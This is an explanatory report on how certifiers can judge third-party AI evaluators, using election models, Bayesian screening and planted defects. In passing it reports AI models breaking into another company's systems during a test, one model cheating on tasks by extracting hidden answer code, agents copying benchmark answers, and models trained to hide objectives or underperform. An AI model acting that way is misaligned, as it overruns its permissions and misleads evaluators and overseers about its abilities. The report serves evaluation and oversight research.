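# Reputation and re-certification of third-party AI evaluators

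## Who evaluates AI systems, and what cannot be seen about the evaluators

A third-party AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI system, or examines the safety practices of the company that built it (the developer), and reports what it finds. Customers, insurers and governments turn to evaluators because developers keep much of the relevant information confidential, often for good reasons, and because a company selling a product is a poor judge of its safety. Outside evaluation helps, but someone who cannot tell whether an AI system is safe can rarely tell whether the people testing it are any good.

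One remedy is reputation, which is the probability that observers assign to an evaluator being competent or honest, given its record so far. Clients and the public can avoid an evaluator whose reputation has fallen. The other remedy is re-certification, in which a certifier, such as a state agency, decides at regular intervals whether to renew an evaluator's right to practise. Both remedies use the evaluator's record, so their success depends on how much that record reveals and on how evaluators behave once they know that someone is keeping it.

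### What evaluators do

Evaluators test what AI systems can do, look for bad behaviour, and assess how companies manage safety, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

A capability test measures what a system can do when someone pushes it to do its best, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice with dangerous biology. If the system proves highly capable, the developer may add safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests. A propensity test measures what the system tends to do without being asked, such as lying or going beyond its instructions. The best known are "scheming" tests, which give a model the chance to do something and hide it from its users. Their results are harder to interpret than those of capability tests. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK's AI Security Institute complained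 in July 2025 that many scheming tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions.

Reviews of safety practices examine the company rather than the model. In March 2026, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. That month METR also published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

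Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, distinguishes producing facts (running the attack, measuring the capability) from analysing others' evidence. These jobs call for different talents, and Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should do both. If he is right, a good record at one is weak evidence of skill at the other, and a single certificate for "AI evaluation" would cover too much.

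The terms are still used loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a system or organisation, "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, and "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party that gives assurance about claims or compliance with standards. People commonly call an organisation that does any of these an evaluator. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, also includes lending a developer expertise or extra staff during busy periods among the functions of outside assessors, though this work involves no judging.

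### The organisations, and the demand for them in 2026

Non-profits do much of the best-known testing of AI systems. Beth Barnes told TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she founded METR in 2022, after leaving the developer OpenAI, in part because she thought a neutral third party should be developing such tests. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) groups METR with Transluce and Apollo Research, and describes such evaluators as mostly non-profits. Apollo specialises in testing whether models covertly work against their developers. The non-profit SecureBio tests what models can do in biology.

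Commercial evaluators range from small specialists to large consulting firms. EquiStamp builds and runs tests. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic. In February 2025, Scale AI, which mainly sells training data to AI companies, became the first outside evaluator to test models on behalf of the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

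Government institutes make up the remaining group. They include the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links such bodies. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. The field as a whole is small. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for laws on evaluators, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

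Until the summer of 2026, few people outside the industry had heard of any third-party AI evaluator. Then in July, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Admissions of similar incidents followed. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. On September 29 President Trump presented a voluntary accord in which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord in November when it signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the commercial firm Goodfire. Several US laws and bills now provide for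 "independent verification organisations", which are evaluators that a public body designates or licenses.

Third-party AI evaluation is a young field that has to grow fast, and somebody has to decide who can work in it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

### Hidden competence, hidden effort and capture

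Hidden competence is an evaluator's level of skill, which the evaluator knows but the certifier cannot observe. An incompetent team has as much reason to apply for a certificate as a competent one, and the certifier cannot tell them apart when they apply. Economists call this problem adverse selection.

The skill in AI testing lies largely in drawing out what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum points out that models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so a team that tries only one wording may record a failure where a better team would have recorded a success. An unskilled team can also overestimate a model. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The model cheated often, and in one task it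 extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success, and 71 hours with those attempts excluded (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR concluded that none of these figures was a robust measurement.

A weaker team might have missed the cheating and published a single number with no caveats. A reader without the raw data could easily think that report was the better of the two.

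A certifier cannot observe how diligently an evaluator works. This hidden effort creates moral hazard, because the evaluator must do the hard work while most of the benefit goes to other people. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to rerun old tests. Many leading models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the scores no longer distinguish them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A client asked EquiStamp for a "hard mode" version of one popular test, in which a model would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that to build it responsibly, the firm would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 apiece, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. An evaluator that wanted to avoid this effort could run last year's test and truthfully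 report that the new model scored about as well as the old one, but could miss a dangerous new ability.

Time spent is a poor measure of an evaluator's effort, because the developer often decides how long the evaluator has. NPR found that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. A thin report may therefore result from too little time rather than too little effort.

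Capture is an evaluator's willingness to soften its verdict for a developer that pays it or grants it access. An evaluator can do this without lying, for example by changing "we found evidence of" to "we could not rule out", or by moving a worrying result from the summary to an appendix. The conditions for capture exist even where no capture has occurred. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR said the review concerned only confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone. But it added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and it warned readers against treating the exercise as robust formal oversight. Nothing suggests that METR softened anything, but a captured evaluator could publish the same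 reassurance, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

AI companies can capture an evaluator without paying it. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Because developers grant that access voluntarily, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side". *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that fees, shares in the developer and the prospect of a job there strengthen this incentive.

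These problems are awkward for the certifier because any of them can produce a false pass (a favourable verdict on a system with a serious defect). An able, diligent and honest evaluator will sometimes produce one too, through bad luck.

### Why certification resembles an election

Voters are in much the same position with politicians. They cannot write a contract that covers what a president should do in every situation, and they cannot watch the work. They see a result, such as the state of the economy, which reflects the politician's ability and effort and a good deal of luck. Then they can keep the politician or choose another. Political economists have modelled repeated elections this way since the 1970s. They call the voter a principal, someone who needs a job done, and the politician the agent who does it.

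The certifier corresponds to the voter, the evaluator to the politician, a certificate to a term of office, and its renewal to an election. A detailed contract is as impractical here as in politics because testing methods go out of date within months. A certifier that had required one particular cybersecurity test in 2025 would, by 2026, have been rewarding evaluators for a test that was no longer useful.

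A certifier can use renewal decisions to screen evaluators, by keeping good ones and removing bad ones, and to discipline them, by giving each a reason to work harder or report more honestly in order to be renewed. A rule may do one well and the other poorly. Screening would still be possible if every evaluator worked equally hard whatever the rule, and discipline would still be possible if all were equally skilled.

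Discipline depends on whether evaluators believe the certifier's threats, and therefore on commitment, the certifier's ability to stick to an announced renewal rule when it would later prefer not to. Voters have hardly any commitment, because nobody can bind them to remove a politician they would rather keep when the election comes. A public agency can write its rule into a regulation, but it can usually find a reason to grant an exception.

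The comparison between evaluators and politicians is imperfect in several ways. Politicians are not paid, at least openly, by the industries that voters want them to regulate, but evaluators are often in a position close to that. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly for now, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. An evaluator funded directly by a developer answers both to that developer, which can end its contract, and to a certifier, which can end its certificate, and the two may want different verdicts.

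An office also has only one holder at a time, whereas many evaluators work at once, which should help a certifier by letting it compare them. Comparison is less useful when evaluators do different work, as they do under OpenAI's November agreements. Apollo Research looks for covert subversion, METR studies the company's largest training run of a certain type, and Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role seems a lot like contract work. If a certifier ranked the three by the number of defects they found, the ranking would reflect their assignments as much as their skill.

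A defect that an evaluator missed may come to light years after the evaluator's certificate is renewed, or never, if the developer retires the system first. Even a known failure can be hard to attribute to anyone. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Confidentiality adds to the difficulty. In November 2026, Anthropic redacted much of a METR report on the pace of Anthropic's research, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A certifier can partly get around these problems by planting defects in a test case, so that it knows what the evaluator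 should have found.

### A running example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument. Suppose that half of all applicants for a certificate are competent. Each term, every evaluator examines one system with one serious defect, and by the end of the term the certifier learns whether the evaluator found it. An evaluator can work, which takes time and money, or coast. The evaluator's chance of finding the defect is as follows.

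| | Works | Coasts |
|---|---|---|
| Competent evaluator | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Incompetent evaluator | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Luck matters in every cell, since a competent evaluator that works still misses one defect in ten and an incompetent one finds three in ten. Effort makes no difference to an incompetent evaluator, which lacks the skill to use the extra hours. When a competent evaluator coasts, its success rate falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, which is hard to spot in a short record but doubles the rate of missed defects. There is no capture for now, so an evaluator that finds the defect reports it.

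The prior is the probability the certifier assigns to an evaluator being competent before seeing any of its results. Here it is 0.5 because half of the applicants are competent. The posterior is the same probability after the certifier has considered the results. It rises when the evaluator finds a defect and falls when it misses one. An evaluator's reputation for competence is its current posterior, which becomes the prior for the next term.

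The discount factor measures how much a benefit one term from now is worth to the evaluator today. With a discount factor of 0.9, a $100,000 fee next term is worth $90,000 today. The discount factor is low for an evaluator that expects to leave the business soon, and for one whose certificate runs for many years, because the next renewal is far off. A lower discount factor makes the threat of losing the certificate less effective at getting the evaluator to work.

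With these numbers, the certifier would struggle to commit to dismissing evaluators that coast. Suppose it is almost certain that an evaluator is competent and that it coasted last term. If the certifier keeps this evaluator and the coasting continues, the next defect will be found with probability 0.8. With a new applicant, even one sure to work if competent, the probability is only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. So even if the certifier has promised to dismiss anyone who coasts, it does better at renewal by keeping this evaluator, and the evaluator can work this out too.

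## What an evaluator's track record reveals about its skill

A certifier learns about an evaluator's skill by asking how likely its results would have been if it were competent, and how likely if it were not. Bayes' rule turns the two answers into a new probability, and the arithmetic is easiest with odds. The odds that an evaluator is competent are the probability that it is competent divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, or even odds, and a probability of 0.75 to odds of 3 to 1. After each result, the certifier calculates:

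posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a result is the probability that a competent evaluator would produce it divided by the probability that an incompetent one would. If both are equally likely to produce it, the ratio is 1 and the result doesn't change the odds that the evaluator is competent.

### One find and one miss

In the running example, a new evaluator starts at even odds of being competent. Suppose for now that competent evaluators work, and so find the defect with probability 0.9, while incompetent ones find it with probability 0.3. A find then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, so one find raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. A miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, so one miss lowers the odds to 1 to 7, a probability of 0.125.

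Missing a defect lowers the odds that an evaluator is competent by more than finding one raises them, because incompetent evaluators often find defects by luck, but competent evaluators that make an effort seldom miss them. An evaluator that misses its first defect needs two finds to bring its odds of being competent back above even.

The same results are weaker evidence if competent evaluators make little effort. A find raises the probability that the evaluator is competent to only 0.73, and a miss lowers it to only 0.22. The certifier therefore has to judge how hard competent evaluators work before it can interpret a record. That effort also depends on how the certifier decides renewals.

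### How many cases screening takes

Suppose the certifier wants odds of 99 to 1 before it treats an evaluator as competent. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so it is convenient to measure evidence in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Getting from even odds to 99 to 1 takes ln 99, or about 4.60 nats. Each find adds ln 3, about 1.10 nats, and each miss subtracts ln 7, about 1.95. A competent evaluator that works finds nine defects in ten, so on average it gains

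0.9 × 1.10 − 0.1 × 1.95 ≈ 0.79 nats per case.

Each case adds an average of 0.79 nats of evidence, a quantity statisticians call the expected log-likelihood ratio. Screening requires 4.60 nats, so it takes about six cases (4.60 / 0.79 ≈ 5.8). If competent evaluators put in less effort, the average falls to 0.53 nats and screening takes about nine cases.

The division is an approximation, because it treats evidence as a steady flow when it really comes in jumps. The exact average for competent evaluators is about six and a half cases. About 59% of them find five defects in a row and pass after five cases, while one early miss raises the number to seven. An incompetent evaluator has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching the threshold by luck.

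Screening takes only six cases if the certifier knows the truth about all six. If only 2% of evaluations are followed by an event that shows who was right, the average evaluation yields 0.02 × 0.79, or about 0.016 nats, and screening takes about 290 evaluations.

Even that may be optimistic, because it assumes that the defects an evaluator finds become public as often as the ones it misses. If developers fix every defect that evaluators find, only the missed ones can cause trouble later. Suppose that 2% of missed defects do. A competent evaluator then has a visible failure in 0.2% of its evaluations and an incompetent one in 1.4%. Each evaluation without a visible failure is very weak evidence of competence, and it takes about 560 of them to reach odds of 99 to 1 that the evaluator is competent.

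| What the certifier learns | Nats per evaluation | Evaluations to reach 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The truth about every case, if competent evaluators work | 0.79 | 6 |
| The truth about every case, if competent evaluators coast | 0.53 | 9 |
| The truth about 2% of cases | 0.016 | 290 |
| 2% of missed defects, and no finds | 0.008 | 560 |

### Why AI evaluation sits near the bad end

Serious AI failures are rare as well as slow to appear, and few developers work at the frontier. Six companies signed the September 2026 accord. If each released five major models a year, a single evaluator that tested all of them would need almost ten years to complete 290 evaluations. Real evaluators would take longer because they test only some of these models.

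When a developer acts on an evaluator's warning, the outcome no longer shows whether the warning was right. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The developer adds safeguards, and no attack follows. But no attack would have followed if the evaluator had been wrong, either. False alarms are therefore seldom discovered, and an evaluator that exaggerates can seem careful. Evaluators can also miss real dangers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that more access and more time would reduce both kinds of error.

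An evaluator can prove some of its findings by demonstrating them. When METR broke through part of Anthropic's monitoring, it could show the company the holes. But a certifier would still not know how many holes METR had missed. Brundage and colleagues similarly write that the worst behaviour any evaluation finds sets only a lower limit on the harm a system could do.

A visible failure can also be weak evidence about an evaluator's skill. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. If a model behaves well in every reasonable test but badly after release, a competent evaluator would probably have passed it too, so the likelihood ratio of that failure is close to 1.

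Evidence also goes stale, because a team that was good at testing last year's chatbots may be poor at testing this year's agents. Suppose the certifier discounts its accumulated evidence by 10% before each new evaluation. The total levels off at around 7.9 nats, which is plenty, if the certifier learns the truth about every case, but at around 0.16 nats if it learns the truth about only 2% of them. In the second case, however long the record grows, the evidence on average moves the certifier only from its initial 50% to about 54%.

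### How much evaluators disagree

A certifier that cannot check evaluators' verdicts against events might compare evaluators with one another. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a well-controlled comparison by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. They tested whether AI agents leak private information during office work, such as arranging a meeting with another company. Both institutes ran the same three models through the same twelve scenarios, ten times each, and used the same AI model as the judge, but each built its own testing software.

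On the six scenarios from Singapore, Model B did everything correctly and safely in 58% of the Singapore institute's runs and 35% of the Korean institute's. On correctness alone, it ranked first of the three agents in Singapore's runs and last in Korea's. The institutes agreed much better on safety, where Model B met every criterion in 100% and 98% of runs. The scores alone do not show which institute did the better work, or whether either did anything wrong.

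To settle such a disagreement, people have to examine how the tests were run. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes an earlier trial in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same openly available model. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and how long an answer it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7% because the American team had spent extra time improving its prompts. An outsider could have mistaken the programming slip for a lack of skill, and the extra work on prompts for a better model.

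An evaluator's setup choices matter more when a test gives the model more freedom to act on its own. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, developers' scores match independent runs, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. On SWE-bench Verified, once a standard coding test, changing only the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) moved results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

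### Errors in published evaluations

In March 2026 METR fixed a statistical mistake in how it calculates time horizons. The correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). That change was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already reported. For Claude Opus 4.5, *Time horizon limitations* (METR, 2026) estimates a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

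*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that a separate scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's task sets, led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. METR disclosed this mistake as well. A certifier that counted corrections against evaluators would mark METR down and favour a rival that never rechecked its work.

Many evaluators use the same tests, so flaws in those tests can affect all of their results. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to look for faulty tasks in 168 benchmarks. When they removed the faulty tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports scoring errors at "a material rate" among 150 runs that five benchmarks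 had scored as failures, but it did not cover runs wrongly scored as successes.

Apart from the statistical mistake that METR fixed in March, all these errors made models look less capable than they were. In a test of a dangerous ability, errors in that direction lead to false passes.

### Publishing methods and transcripts

Outsiders can catch such errors if evaluators publish their methods and the transcripts of what the models did, but a score alone can be badly misleading. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes web-browsing agents that were supposed to answer factual questions by doing research. Several found the test's data in a public repository, noted that it was a benchmark for AI systems, and copied the answers. Only someone who read the logs would know that the high score did not reflect research ability.

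Evaluators publish the least about the safety claims that matter most. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the more consequential a safety claim is, the harder it is to reproduce. Outsiders can often rerun a benchmark, but the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release usually comes with no method they can trace. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall right now".

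Evaluators have good reasons for secrecy. They hold developers' confidential information, and developers could train models on any test that becomes public. METR keeps about 85% of its time-horizon tasks private. When it excluded the public ones, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to a little over 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. But these figures alone are not enough to rule out that training on the public tasks raised the original estimate.

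A certifier could get around the secrecy by reading evaluators' logs in confidence, as inspectors of financial audit firms read those firms' working papers. It would need staff who could recognise a poor test. The logs would also record only what the evaluator did, and an incompetent team's worst failing may be that it never thought of a crucial experiment.

### A second team

The certifier can also have another team repeat the evaluation, as some regulators do when they "back-check" pollution auditors. The other team should not know the original verdict. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) criticises crime laboratories where the person checking a colleague's conclusion already knows what it was. Scurich and Albright argue that such checks tend to reinforce errors and create a false impression of agreement.

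If the other team can demonstrate a defect, the original evaluator missed it, and the certifier knows the right answer in that case. Often neither team can prove its verdict, for example when the question is whether a model would sabotage its users' work. The value of the comparison then depends heavily on who does the checking. If the certifier knows that the checkers are competent and work hard, it can use their verdicts as an answer key that is wrong one time in ten. A competent evaluator that works hard will agree with them 82% of the time and an incompetent one 34%, so screening takes nine or ten cases, compared with six if the certifier knew the truth.

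Now suppose the certifier draws new checkers for each case from the general pool, in which only half of the teams are competent. A competent evaluator agrees with them 58% of the time and an incompetent one 46%, and screening takes about 160 cases. Both calculations assume that the teams make their mistakes independently. If an evaluator and a checker run the same faulty benchmark, they may agree and both be wrong.

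Re-evaluation also requires access to the same model, which developers often replace. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot replicate a result unless the developer keeps the tested version available. They also note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A second team would usually have to start after the model was in use.

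### Proficiency tests

Laboratories that analyse blood, soil or concrete face a similar problem, and many of them have to take proficiency tests to become or remain accredited. An organiser sends every laboratory the same material and compares the results. The international standard for organisers is ISO/IEC 17043. *Interlaboratory Comparative Tests in Ready-Mixed Concrete Quality Assessment* explains that the 2010 edition treats proficiency testing as an assessment against pre-established criteria, made by comparing laboratories.

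According to *OPCW Proficiency Test*, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) designates a laboratory to analyse samples from its inspections only after the laboratory is accredited and has succeeded in at least three consecutive tests. With the running example's numbers, a competent evaluator that works would find all three of three planted defects 73% of the time, and an incompetent one 2.7% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 27, which raises the certifier's probability that the evaluator is competent from 0.5 to 0.96. Retakes weaken this evidence, because an incompetent evaluator that could sit ten tests would have about a 16% chance of succeeding in three in a row. The certifier should therefore look at the whole record, not just the streak.

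Proficiency tests can also be too easy. Firearms examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a particular bullet, usually make errors on 1% or less of the items in tests from a major commercial provider, and they cite these results in court. Scurich and Albright note that the provider's president acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. In 2023 the company issued a harder test, in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the reference gun. One was easy because it came from a different type of gun, and 98% of examiners ruled it out. For the other three, 19% of answers wrongly declared a match.

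Each easy test provides very little evidence of an evaluator's skill. If competent evaluators passed 99% of the time and incompetent ones 95%, a certifier would need nearly 190 tests to reach odds of 99 to 1 that an evaluator is competent. A commercial test provider would be under pressure to make its tests easy, since its customers would be the evaluators who want to pass.

Scoring is also difficult. About half the answers on the three harder bullets were "inconclusive", so the error rate depends on how one counts them. An AI evaluator that always writes "we could not rule out" will rarely give an answer that a certifier can mark wrong. Some schemes score people against the consensus of all participants, which would be risky in a young field where most participants might share a blind spot.

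Laboratories usually know when they are taking a proficiency test. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, some may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although they would analyse a routine sample only once. There is anecdotal evidence that some stop other work to concentrate on the test. AI evaluators could similarly assign the test to their best staff and rerun it until they were sure of the result.

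### Planted defects

The certifier can avoid this by hiding the test among ordinary work. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which serves the city's police, has done so since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its quality staff disguise the tests. They buy blood with a known alcohol content, remove the vendor's label and invent a suspect. They get a genuine case number from the police records system, and the sample travels through the police property room like any other. For fingerprint cases, the centre had staff members' prints added to a local database under false names. Between 2015 and 2018 the staff submitted 973 such samples. The laboratory completed 901, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

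Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on test samples disguised as routine work than on declared test samples.

Researchers have already planted defects in AI models. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an earlier "auditing game" in which developers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four teams discovered it. Designers of such games have to make the flaw hard to find, because a model that reveals its flaw when questioned is a poor stand-in for one that conceals it. They also have to give the teams enough access. In another game, teams that could only send the model questions were unable to identify models that deliberately underperformed, so a certifier could easily mistake a lack of access for a lack of skill. The certifier also can't reuse a game with people who have learned the answer.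 With only a few dozen evaluators in the world, news of a planted defect would spread quickly, and the certifier would have to keep making new ones.

Careless design can make a planted case a poor test of an evaluator's skill. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested an AI auditor on medical models with deliberate flaws. Before the first run, the researchers noticed that when the auditor's tool failed, its error messages exposed the layer of code that inserted the flaws. They also found that one planted flaw had almost no effect on the model's output, and they replaced it. An evaluator that missed such a flaw would have lost marks unfairly.

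Disguising a test case is harder with AI systems than with blood samples, because an evaluator usually knows whose model it is testing and roughly when the launch is due. The certifier could ask a developer to slip in an altered copy of a real model, but a developer that wanted to keep a friendly evaluator in business could warn it.

An evaluator that recognises a planted case will work hard only on that case. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated the same behaviour in a company that reports a figure to an auditor over twelve rounds. The company knew which rounds the auditor would check, so it reported honestly in those and inflated the figure in the rest, and the auditor measured no discrepancy. The company lost this advantage when the auditor chose the rounds at random and kept the choice private. A certifier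 should likewise plant its cases at random and tell nobody which they are. If it planted one evaluation in ten and no evaluator could spot the planted ones, screening would take about 60 evaluations instead of 290.

If evaluators could recognise planted cases, a competent one that made an effort only on those would find 90% of the planted defects but 80% of the real ones. Its record would look like a diligent evaluator's, but it would miss twice as many real defects. The certifier could still distinguish it from an incompetent evaluator in about six planted cases, because in the running example effort doesn't improve an incompetent evaluator's results. In practice, an incompetent evaluator might hire a better team whenever it recognised a test, and then its record wouldn't reveal its skill either.

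## How a renewal decision screens and motivates at once

The certifier's decision about whom to keep can also motivate evaluators to put in effort, if they expect a good record to bring renewal. Political economists first studied only the effect on effort, in models where all politicians are equally able.

### Renewal as a reward for effort

Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, assumed that every politician would like to spend more public money than voters want, because some of the excess comes back as "political income", such as campaign contributions or the promise of a job. Voters set a limit on spending and re-elect anyone who respects it. A politician weighs the gain from breaking the limit now against the loss of the next term. The strictest limit that politicians will still respect leaves them a political income of

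m × (1 − e^(−rT)) + (w − s) × e^(−rT)

where m is the political income they could take with no control at all, T is the length of a term, r is their discount rate, w is what they could earn elsewhere and s is their salary. If the salary matches outside earnings, the second part is zero. With a discount rate of 5% a year, voters then have to tolerate about 18% of m if terms last four years, and about 10% if they last two. Control improves when elections are more frequent or the salary is higher.

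The formula does not include the number of terms still to come. A politician who hopes for one more term behaves as well as one who hopes for ten, but a politician in the final term has no later term to lose and takes the full m. Barro therefore considered limits on tenure undesirable, because they make final terms more common. He added in a footnote that voters would rather elect someone with many terms ahead than someone about to enter a final term, and that if they choose on that basis, they weaken their control over past performance.

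*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) adds luck to the incumbent's results. The incumbent sees how favourable conditions are and then decides how hard to work, while voters see only the combined result of effort and conditions. Voters use a cut-off rule, re-electing the incumbent only if the result reaches a fixed level. The incumbent works just hard enough to reach that level when conditions make it worthwhile, and otherwise makes no effort.

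Voters in this model cannot commit to the rule, so they need a reason to follow it when the election comes. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment on Ferejohn's article, explain why they have no reason to depart from it. The poor result is already in the past, the replacement is identical to the incumbent, and nobody's future behaviour depends on what the voters do now. They lose nothing by carrying out the threat, so any cut-off is credible. (Gieczewski and Li also correct Ferejohn's conclusion that the cut-off should stay constant, which matters for long careers.)

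The running example gives the same result if all evaluators are competent and can serve any number of terms. Suppose a certificate is worth 10 per term, effort costs 0.6, the discount factor is 0.9, and the certifier drops any evaluator that misses a defect. An evaluator that always works keeps its certificate with probability 0.9 each term, so the present value of holding the certificate is V = 10 − 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, or about 49. Every evaluator works, because coasting for a term would save only 0.6 but would lower the chance of renewal by 0.1, an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.9 × 49, or about 4.5.

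This discipline depends on the certifier being exactly indifferent between the old evaluator and a new one. If replacing an evaluator cost even a little, the certifier would prefer to keep one that had missed a defect, unless that leniency would lead other evaluators to make less effort.

### Hidden ability and a two-term limit

Banks and Sundaram combined hidden effort with hidden ability in two papers. The first is *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in a Repeated Elections Model* (1993), which Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, list among the few models of selection that go beyond two periods or a two-term limit. The second, *Optimal Retention in Agency Problems* (1998), has a two-term limit, which matters a great deal.

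Squintani assumes in the lecture notes *Models of Elections* that a principal lives forever and employs one agent at a time, each for at most two terms. Each agent knows its own ability, which is drawn at random from several levels, and chooses its effort in each term. Additional effort is less burdensome for an abler agent. The principal can't observe ability or effort. It sees only a result, which depends on effort and luck, and more effort makes a high result more likely. The principal cannot pay bonuses or impose fines. After an agent's first term, it can only keep the agent or draw a new one from the pool. It also cannot commit in advance to a renewal rule, so at each renewal it does whatever is best for it from then on.

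Banks and Sundaram prove that, under general conditions, this game has an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own) where the principal uses a cut-off rule and more capable agents do better work. Retained agents always become less productive in their second term, but they are still more productive on average than newcomers because the principal has kept the better ones.

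The proof starts with the second term, when no further renewal is possible. Agents then make only the effort they would choose for its own sake, perhaps out of professional pride. More able agents choose to make more effort because they find it easier. Now suppose that the principal renews only agents whose first-term results reach a cut-off. More able agents value a second term more and find effort easier, so they work harder in the first term as well.

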